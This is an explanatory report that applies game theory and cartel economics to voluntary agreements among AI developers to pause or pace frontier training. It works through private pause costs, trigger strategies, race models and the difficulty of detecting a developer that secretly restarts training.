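# Voluntary agreements among AI developers to pause training or share compute: whether they hold when costs are private

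## What developers would agree to, and what each knows only about itself

In a voluntary pause agreement, AI developers promise to halt or slow the training of frontier models together, though no law requires them to. Frontier models are those at or near the highest current level of capability, and developers are the companies that train them. Some agreements also include a promise to share compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI models need. Economists have long studied such promises among cartels, and arms control researchers have studied them among states. They became a practical question for AI in 2026, when the heads of several developers said publicly that the field should move more slowly. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a similar petition. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone, according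 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depend on acting together. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) interprets the developers' later statements as an admission that they trust neither themselves nor their rivals in an open race. So each company claims to prefer that everyone slow down, but suspects that somebody would not.

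A conditional promise is also easy to make. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that an earlier pledge by the developer Anthropic to slow down if every rival did will never take effect, because some rival will always refuse. That may be too cynical, depending on whether the agreement is self-enforcing, which can't be judged from its wording alone. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without a court to compel them, given how the others would respond to a breach.

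### Pausing, pacing and sharing compute

A pause halts training or other capability research for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Pacing means developing more slowly than one could, without stopping. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight describes pacing agreements as coordinated commitments to slow the growth of capabilities until safety research catches up.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast can disagree sharply about whether to pause or slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable and argues for slowing down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international deal. Pausing and slowing down overlap in practice.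 Amodei's suggestions for legislation include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next, which would slow development through a series of short pauses.

The choice between pausing and pacing matters for an agreement among rivals because it affects whether they can check compliance. An observer could in principle tell whether a training run has stopped. To tell whether a developer is pacing itself, the observer would have to compare its speed with the speed it could have reached, and only the developer has much idea what that was.

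In a compute-sharing agreement, rival developers lend, pool or jointly run compute. Rivals already sell compute to each other. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That deal is a rental, whereas the sharing agreements in this report make access to compute part of what rivals promise each other, as when a developer that pauses lends out machines it would otherwise leave idle.

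### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed early design for a joint pause is the five-step scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It proposes that developers pause whenever a test finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in anyone's model, rather than on a fixed date.

1. **Test.** Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
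2. **Pause.** When a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with similar models, and holds back their deployment. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. **Notify.** The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
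5. **Resume.** Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting above the threshold that triggered the pause.

The steps stay the same across four versions of the scheme. The versions differ in who holds the power at each point.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who notifies the others | Who checks compliance | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
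| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Whoever publishes the results | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer alone |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
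| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to voluntary pausing. They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best available balance of desirability and feasibility, and they want a legal requirement eventually. They treat competition law as a serious obstacle, though it affects the versions differently. They doubt that developers would sign a contract, and they note that in many jurisdictions it is hard to force a party to perform one. A developer could treat the fine as the price of restarting, and only that developer would have the facts needed to judge whether it was worth paying.

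Alaga and Schuett concede that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they list. They also leave the danger threshold, the safety threshold and the meaning of a "similar" model undefined. Without these definitions, a developer that agrees to pause until a condition is met does not know how long the pause will last, so it can only guess at its own cost when it signs. Developers will also have a stake in where the thresholds are set. A company that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and Alaga and Schuett also worry that a company in the lead might trigger one dishonestly to hold its rivals back.

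### What a pause costs

A developer's pause cost is what it loses by pausing, apart from what it loses if a rival defects by breaking the agreement, openly or in secret. Public argument about slowing down usually treats the two losses as one. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and most expensive stage of building it) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a cost of pausing while rivals continue. If every rival had stopped for the same six weeks, the gaps between them would have stayed roughly the same, and Anthropic's pause cost would have been whatever losses remained.

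Lost revenue is the obvious remaining cost. Alaga and Schuett speak of millions or even billions of dollars. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to the company's share-sale prospectus, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month joint pause would not destroy that whole share, because customers buy the newest model partly to avoid settling for a rival's, and no participant would have a newer one to offer. Developers outside the agreement still could. Freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by only about four months, on an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Yeni Şafak cites, so a long pause would let them close in on everyone who had signed. Once a company publishes accounts, others can see its past sales but not its forecast of what the postponed model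 would have earned.

The cost of idle compute is easier to estimate. Developers rent capacity years ahead and owe much of the bill whether or not they use it. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers consume, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers are free to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that some $70.7 billion of the company's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That averages about $8 billion every six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of the company's compute spending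 in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that share held and all of that capacity stood idle, a six-week pause would waste something over $5 billion.

The compute freed by a pause almost certainly would not all stand idle. Anthropic says it is short of compute and has more customer demand than it can serve, so a good part of the freed capacity could go to paying users and some of the rest to safety work. The amount wasted depends on how much could be moved and how fast, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and customers. An outsider can therefore estimate the cost of the compute fairly well, but has little basis for estimating how much of it would be wasted.

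Until recently, it was hard for outsiders to see even how much Anthropic had committed to spend on computing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Reuters put the company's planned spending at no less than $518 billion in September 2026, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In October, when Anthropic had blacked out the total in its public filing, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. An amended filing in November gave a figure of roughly $900 billion (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* has $895.4 billion and EconoTimes $900.9 billion). The estimates use different definitions, so the differences between them are not all error. But these commitments were the part of Anthropic's pause cost most clearly fixed by contract and easiest to count, and they became public because the company was selling shares.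 OpenAI, its closest rival, has postponed its own listing.

Staff losses are harder to estimate. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, argues that a pause would fall hardest on the researchers who train frontier models, who have high status and long records inside the company and could take what they know to a competitor that has not paused. A reader's comment under the essay adds that employees paid partly in shares of future profits would also lose out if the company stopped capability work. A joint pause would reduce departures to competitors, since most of them depend on a rival still hiring for such work. Axios reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models. If enough people at a company feel that way, racing might drive staff out instead. Rivals can see departures once they happen, but management has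 a better idea in advance of who would leave.

Alaga and Schuett think developers could overcome the threat of investors withdrawing funding, since a coordinated pause would leave investors few better developers to fund. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, but this one recent market reaction is ambiguous because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day. Shareholders' power over the decision to pause also depends on a company's governing rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' interests against a public benefit purpose, and a voting structure that gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. These rules are public, but only the founders could know how heavily they would weigh safety against money when the choice came, and even they may not know.

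A developer's most private information is probably how well it expects the training run that a pause would postpone to go. Anthropic warns investors that no run is certain to succeed, Financial Express reports. A developer gives up little by waiting if its next model looks disappointing, but a great deal if it has just found a better method, which it has strong reason to keep secret.

### Hidden information and hidden action

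The cost of a pause to a developer is hidden information, which exists before any agreement is signed but which other developers can't see. Secretly restarting training after signing is hidden action. Economists usually call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard, and the two need different remedies. An inspector in a data centre might establish that no large training run is under way without learning what the pause costs. A rival would need the company's full accounts for that, and they wouldn't show whether a run had started last night.

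Anthropic's delay illustrates the second problem. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. It still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even when a developer pauses sincerely, it can be unclear what the pause covers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay and expected it to make up part of the lost time. Alaga and Schuett are confident that pausing developers should stop publishing related research but less sure that they should stop doing it. They warn that improvements made during a pause could produce a sudden jump in capability once it ends.

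### A running example

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of moves. An equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player could do better by changing only its own move. A player's type is what only that player knows about itself, here mostly its pause cost. Its rivals know only the range of possible costs and how likely each one is. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

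This report's own example uses round numbers for easy arithmetic, not data from real companies. In every period, two developers each choose to pause or to race. Before subtracting the cost of pausing, each gets 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. A developer that pauses also loses its private cost c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. The two developers' costs are independent and stay the same in every period.

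| This developer's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 10 − c | 2 − c |
| It races | 12 | 4 |

The drop from 10 to 2 in the top row is the damage from a rival's defection, so c does not include that damage.

Suppose the developers meet only once. If the rival pauses, a developer gets 12 from racing and 10 − c from pausing. If the rival races, the developer gets 4 from racing and 2 − c from pausing. Racing is better by 2 + c in both cases. Since c is never below 0, the difference is at least 2, even for a developer that has no cost of pausing. The only equilibrium is that both race, and each gets 4.

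A developer prefers mutual pausing to mutual racing when 10 − c is greater than 4, which means c is below 6. Three quarters of the possible costs meet that condition, so both developers meet it with probability ¾ × ¾, or 9/16. In those cases the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers end up worse off than if both had paused and neither can fix that alone. In the other 7/16 of cases, at least one developer would prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing, even if the pause were perfectly enforced.

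A developer with c = 2 gets 8 from a joint pause and 4 from a race, so it is sincere when it says it wants everyone to pause, although in a single period it would do even better by cheating. A developer with c = 7 gets only 3 from a joint pause and is better off racing. It can make the same statement, and its rival cannot tell from the wording which type of developer made it.

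## When breaking a pause pays

Two developers that interact only once have no reason to keep a pause, because nothing afterwards depends on what they did. If they interact repeatedly, a developer that cheats may cause the pause to end and lose its future benefits. Whether that loss outweighs the gain from cheating depends on the payoffs and on how much the developer values the future. We assume for now that each developer knows the other's pause cost and sees a restart as soon as it happens.

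### The trigger strategy

Under a trigger strategy, each developer pauses as long as everyone has paused, and races forever once someone breaks the pause. In the running example, suppose a developer with pause cost c faces a rival that follows this strategy.

- If the developer keeps pausing, it gets 10 − c in every period. A payoff that repeats forever is worth that payoff divided by 1 − δ, so the total is (10 − c)/(1 − δ).
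- If it breaks the pause, it gets 12 while its rival is still pausing. From the next period on both race, and it gets 4 each time. The total is 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the pause is at least as good when (10 − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 − c ≥ 12 − 8δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (2 + c)/8.

The same steps work for other payoffs. The pause holds if δ ≥ (temptation − cooperation)/(temptation − race), where "temptation" is the payoff from racing alone, "cooperation" is the payoff from pausing together and "race" is the payoff from racing together.

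| Pause cost c | Payoff per period from a joint pause | Lowest δ at which the pause holds | Value of keeping the pause at δ = 0.9 | Value of breaking it at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 100 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 80 | 48 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 60 | 48 |

At c = 6, the lowest δ that sustains a pause would be 1, because a joint pause is then worth no more to a developer than a race, so the threat of a race deters no one. Repetition can therefore solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't make a developer keep a pause that it likes less than racing. If the two developers' costs differ, whether the agreement holds depends on the developer with the higher cost.

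The threat to race after a breach is believable, since a developer whose rival races does best by racing too. But both developers would do better still by forgiving the breach and resuming the pause, and a developer that expects quick forgiveness is less deterred from breaking it. At δ = 0.9, one period of racing is enough to deter a developer with c = 0, but the punishment has to last two periods when c = 2 and four when c = 4.

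Racing from the start is also an equilibrium for any δ, because neither developer gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race. The condition on δ therefore determines whether a pause can last once both developers expect it to, but not how they come to expect it.

The condition is easier to meet when a period, the time a rival takes to respond, is shorter. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.91 for a one-year period and 0.99 for a one-month period. Either is high enough to sustain the pause when c = 4, so ordinary business impatience would not break it. But δ also depends on the chance that there will be a next period. With one-month periods, a developer with c = 4 keeps the pause only if the chance that the contest ends for reasons neither developer controls is below about 24% a month.

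### More developers or a larger prize

When more developers join a pause, one that breaks it can take customers from more rivals. Suppose each additional pausing rival adds 2 to the payoff from racing alone. For c = 2, the lowest δ that sustains the pause rises from 0.50 with two developers to 0.60 with three and 0.71 with five. For c = 4, it rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and 0.86. The pause also holds only if every member meets the condition, and a larger group is more likely to include one with a high cost.

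A large prize makes a pause even harder to sustain. If racing alone for one period yielded 100 instead of 12, a developer with c = 2 would need a δ of at least 0.96. Even a developer that lost nothing by pausing would cheat at δ = 0.9, because the gain from cheating would be many times larger while the loss from punishment stayed the same.

Economists who model AI races directly have found similar effects. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe for a developer to accept it. Gan measures this risk as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the months. Developers deciding together require a 0.25% reduction, while one of two racing developers requires 5.0%, one of three 8.3%, and one of four 10.6%. Most of the difference comes from competition for the commercial prize.

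These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three racing developers would put half their compute into research, and that choice largely determines the 8.3%. The ranking by number of developers also depends on the assumption that the industry's total hazard stays the same when developers join. If every newcomer adds its own hazard, the pressure from competition peaks at three developers, though the total risk keeps rising in the cases Gan calculates. Gan's developers also choose their speed only once. A voluntary promise to go at the common pace fails in that game because each developer gains by speeding up and the others can't respond. In a repeated game, the threat of a race would have to outweigh that gain for the promise to hold.

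Competition can even push companies to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) when reaching it has negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that all companies do so once their number exceeds a critical level. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the balance towards speed.

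### A race with a finish line

Critics of a pause object that the repeated game is the wrong model for AI. They expect the race to end when one developer reaches a capability that lets it improve too fast for the others to catch up. Its rivals could then no longer punish it for breaking the pause, so the trigger strategy would stop deterring developers when they are most tempted to defect.

The standard argument for this works backwards from the last period. Suppose both developers know that there will be exactly ten periods. In the tenth, they have no future cooperation to lose by racing, so both race. In the ninth, they know that both will race in the tenth whatever they do now, so they again have nothing to lose by racing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the pause never begins, even if both developers have a pause cost of zero.

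But this argument works only if everyone knows in advance which period will be the last. If the contest has a 10% chance of ending after each period, it will certainly end at some point, and on average it lasts ten periods, but the developers never reach a period they know to be the last. With no other discounting, δ is 0.9, and the pause holds for any cost up to 5.2. A reasonable chance of one more period is enough to sustain cooperation, so some critics are wrong to claim that it requires a positive chance of the game going on forever.

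A capability threshold also differs from a date in that it doesn't get closer while every developer has halted training. But chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, so the time needed to reach the threshold after restarting may shrink. In Gan's model, the compute available doubles every six months, so a developer that restarts after a year has four times as much as when it stopped. A pause could therefore become more tempting to break the longer it lasts.

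The stronger part of the objection is that cheating can itself end the race. Suppose a developer that breaks the pause has some chance of winning outright before its rival responds, and that a win is worth 400, five times the value of a permanent joint pause to a developer with c = 2 at δ = 0.9. If it fails to win, both race from then on, as before. The developer keeps the pause as long as its chance of winning outright is below about 10%. If a win is worth 4,000, the limit falls to about 0.9%. So the possibility of an outright win doesn't rule out a pause, but it makes one much harder to sustain when developers think they are a single training run away from winning.

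A race may also end in a setback instead of a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a race in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The winner collects a large prize, but its unsafe choices may cause a setback that wipes out its gains. If each company makes the same choice in every round, two safe companies expect 59 each, while an unsafe company facing a safe one expects 121.6 multiplied by its chance of avoiding the setback. Once the risk of a setback reaches about 51.5%, the unsafe company no longer does better, and safe development by both is an equilibrium without any threat of punishment. Above 92.1%, it is the only equilibrium. These thresholds are very high, partly because the loser's unsafe choices harm no one else. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the same game, explains that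 the setback hits only the winner.

Working backwards can even favour restraint if the danger is shared. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. Continuing raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Suppose one company has stopped, and another month of development would raise the other's profits by 3% but carry a 4% chance of disaster. The other company would then stop too. Because each company can predict this, either can safely stop first, and neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the gain.

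This result depends on each company seeing immediately that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium. Doubts about whether a rival is rational have a similar effect. A more serious limitation for pause agreements is that stopping is permanent in this model. A developer that has paused can start again, so its rival has to consider whether it will restart later as well as whether it has stopped now.

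### From a static race to a choice about pausing

Formal work on AI races began with a model in which teams could not respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

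A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level s for n teams is μ/(en), or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so the added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

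With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information could increase the risk. If the two teams in the first case know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team can see when its rival is close behind and cuts corners to stay ahead.

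Later models added time and the choice to stop. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into rounds, and in each round a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. The chance of disaster rises with the number of rounds in which the winner ignored them. Later models also allowed the loss from a disaster to exceed the gain from winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster leaves a team with a payoff of 0, so it is never worse than losing to a rival at the highest level of enmity.

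*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states deciding whether to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to pause or race. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control costs both states C. The other variables are the capability gap between the states and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

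Suppose two states have equal capability, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and uncertainty is 0.1, the low value the preprint uses for its main case. If both pause, each gets ½ on average. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time but may lose control. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give the following results.

| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win | What the two states do |
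|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Both race |
| Between 1.59 and 8.86 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

A promise is worthless below the middle range and unnecessary above it. The range is wide, and the main obstacle within it is mistrust. Raising the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the point at which a joint pause becomes stable from 1.59 to 0.76. A gap in capability makes the lagging state harder to satisfy. If the leader would win an even contest 73% of the time, it accepts a joint pause at a cost of 0.39, while the laggard requires 2.79.

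The preprint does not show that states have reached any of these thresholds. As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, it cites open letters, polls and the founding of government safety institutes, none of which measures C. The group writes in a plain-language summary, *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), that current investment suggests the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing.

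These results also don't apply directly to developers. A government may count the deaths of its citizens as far worse than losing a race, but a company that cares only about its profits can lose no more than everything it has. If the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is no worse for such a company than being beaten, so C is 0 and it races. By the same formulas, two equal companies of this kind could sustain a joint pause only if W were below about 0.39, meaning that the loser kept more than about 61% of the value of a win. Real executives may well care about more than profit, but an agreement that relies on this depends on their characters.

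### Pacing under a shared risk

Companies that care only about profit can still restrain themselves if the market has room for more than one of them and they can respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) sets out the conditions in a model. In the model, two companies each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

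There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time. The hazard is the rate at which this disaster arrives, and it may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. Before a disaster, a company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

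The assumption that the danger depends only on the leader matters here. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a simpler game in which companies decide whether to let AI improve itself, and their incentives depend on how their risks combine. If the risks from two companies add up, racing is a prisoner's dilemma at a moderate level of risk, and at a high level each company prefers to hold back whatever the other does. If a second racer adds no risk, a high level of risk instead gives a stag hunt, in which each company wants to do the same as the other, because a company has little reason to hold back alone if it believes its rival is already endangering everyone.

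Suppose the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If both pace themselves to stay on the threshold, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). For each unit of starting profit, this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard shortens the time they can expect to enjoy them. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h), where h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising one. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

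h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies give up by pacing. If racing would make profits grow by an extra 1% a month, profit alone can sustain pacing only if the hazard is at least 1% a month, or about an 11% chance of disaster in a year. If the extra growth is 5% a month, the hazard has to be at least 5% a month, or about 45% in a year. Companies that would grow much faster by racing would therefore have to believe the danger was high before profit alone made them slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies cared about any of the wider harm.

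The second cutoff is (1 − g)α. Above it, racing at full speed in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows. For example, if α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Result |
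|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Permanent joint pacing cannot last |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Joint pacing is an equilibrium; racing in every situation is not |

At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be 16% better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a rising hazard whose effective value is also 0.9. A company with a small lead would get 0.3396 from slowing down while its rival catches up and keeps racing, against 0.3448 from racing immediately. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research would make pacing possible at lower hazards. If g rose from ½ to ¾, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and pacing could last even at a hazard of 0.4.

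The trigger strategy works in this model under the same condition. For hazards no higher than the second cutoff, the threat of a permanent race can keep both companies pacing themselves exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Cheating brings no gain because the rival responds at once. The running example gives the same result as periods get shorter, because δ approaches 1 and the condition δ ≥ (2 + c)/8 becomes c < 6, which means that the developer prefers a joint pause to a joint race.

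Unequal starting positions can still prevent cooperation. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits or slows down. The leader therefore has to give up its lead before the two can proceed together. It will do this only if safety research isn't too far behind, because otherwise it would have to wait too long while exposed to danger.

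### When progress stays hidden for a while

Developers use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, the lag. It becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only when the company deploys it. A company that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and the rival's later racing doesn't take that lead away.

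In the example with a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Pacing and cheating are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing can't last if the lag is longer. By then the cheat's lead makes its profits about 36% higher than in an even race. The tolerable lag is very sensitive to the hazard. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag. At 0.6 the tolerable lag shrinks to about 0.09, and below the lower cutoff of 0.5 pacing can't survive even a very short one. These examples show how quickly secrecy erodes an agreement, but their unit of time is arbitrary, so they can't be used to estimate how many weeks of lag a real agreement could tolerate.

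Openness about progress therefore helps when companies meet repeatedly, because each can respond to the other's cheating before the cheater gains much. In Armstrong and colleagues' static race, openness increased the danger, because a team that learned its rival was close could respond only by cutting corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the companies. Their model assumes that everything is revealed for free once the lag is over, but a developer restarting in secret would try to hide its work for longer, and monitoring costs money.

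## Detecting a secret restart, and what it costs

A developer that suspects a rival of restarting will rarely have proof. It may notice a data centre drawing more power than usual, or a new model that seems too good for a company that had stopped training, but either could have an innocent explanation. Much of the theory on this problem comes from the study of cartels, whose members have the same difficulty detecting each other's secret price cuts.

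### Telling cheating from bad luck

Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that companies can keep prices high together only if they can police the agreement, because any member that secretly undercuts the agreed price earns more than one that keeps to it. Once the others notice, they match the cut and undercutting is no longer profitable, so enforcement depends mostly on detection.

The chance of detection rises quickly with the number of people who know. If a rival has an independent probability p of hearing about each price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is 63% for price cuts to 100 customers and nearly 100% for 1,000. Engineers, chip suppliers and power companies all know something about a large training run. If 100 people know and each has a 1% chance of telling, the chance that somebody tells is also 63%, provided they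 decide independently. Colleagues tend to share loyalties and fears, so the true chance may be lower.

A company that hears a rumour still has to decide whether to believe it. Stigler expected the price-cutter to deny everything or blame a disobedient subordinate, so its rivals would have to infer the cut from the customers they lost. But customers also leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 is weak evidence that the die is loaded, since a fair die would produce at least that many losses about 8% of the time. The chance falls to about 2% for at least 40 losses in 100 rounds, and to practically zero for at least 400 in 1,000. A cartel that takes thousands of orders can wait for the evidence to build up, but an AI developer releases only a handful of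 major models a year, so rivals that judge it by its releases could stay suspicious for a long time without learning whether they are right.

Stigler thought the best remedy was to fix each member's share of the market and inspect its output. The equivalent for a pause would be to inspect how developers use their chips instead of guessing from the models they release whether they have restarted training.

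### Why the innocent must sometimes pay

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what a cartel can do when its evidence of cheating is unreliable. Each company in their model knows its own output but sees only the market price, which depends on everyone's output and on unobserved swings in demand. The companies hold back output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. If the price falls below it, they all spend a fixed period producing as much as they would without an agreement, then hold back again.

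In one of their examples, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each punishment lasts ten weeks, so there is about one punishment a year. Nobody has cheated, although to an outsider each punishment looks like a price war after a betrayal. The companies know that nobody has cheated, because the agreement gives each of them good reason to comply, so they attribute a low price to weak demand. They punish anyway, because if they ignored low prices, any of them could raise its output without consequences and would no longer have a reason to comply.

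The running example shows how this would work for a pause. Suppose the developers rely on a public alarm, such as an inspector's report, and cannot otherwise tell whether the rival has restarted. The alarm sounds with probability q in a period when someone has secretly restarted, and with probability f when nobody has. After an alarm, both race forever. Pausing together is worth 6 − c more per period than racing, and because a false alarm may end the pause, this surplus is worth (6 − c)/(1 − δ + δf) in total. Cheating for one period gains 2 + c and raises the chance of losing the surplus by q − f. The pause therefore holds if

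δ(q − f)(6 − c)/(1 − δ + δf) ≥ 2 + c.

The table gives the lowest q that satisfies this at δ = 0.9.

| Pause cost c | No false alarms | False alarm in 5% of periods | False alarm in 10% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 11% | 21% | 31% |
| 4 | 33% | 53% | 73% |

Even quite poor detection can deter a developer that loses little by pausing. A developer with a high pause cost needs much better detection, and false alarms weaken deterrence faster for that developer. If the alarm catches half of all restarts and sounds falsely 5% of the time, it deters a developer with a pause cost of c = 2 but not one with c = 4. Rivals that don't know each other's costs therefore don't know whether their inspections are good enough.

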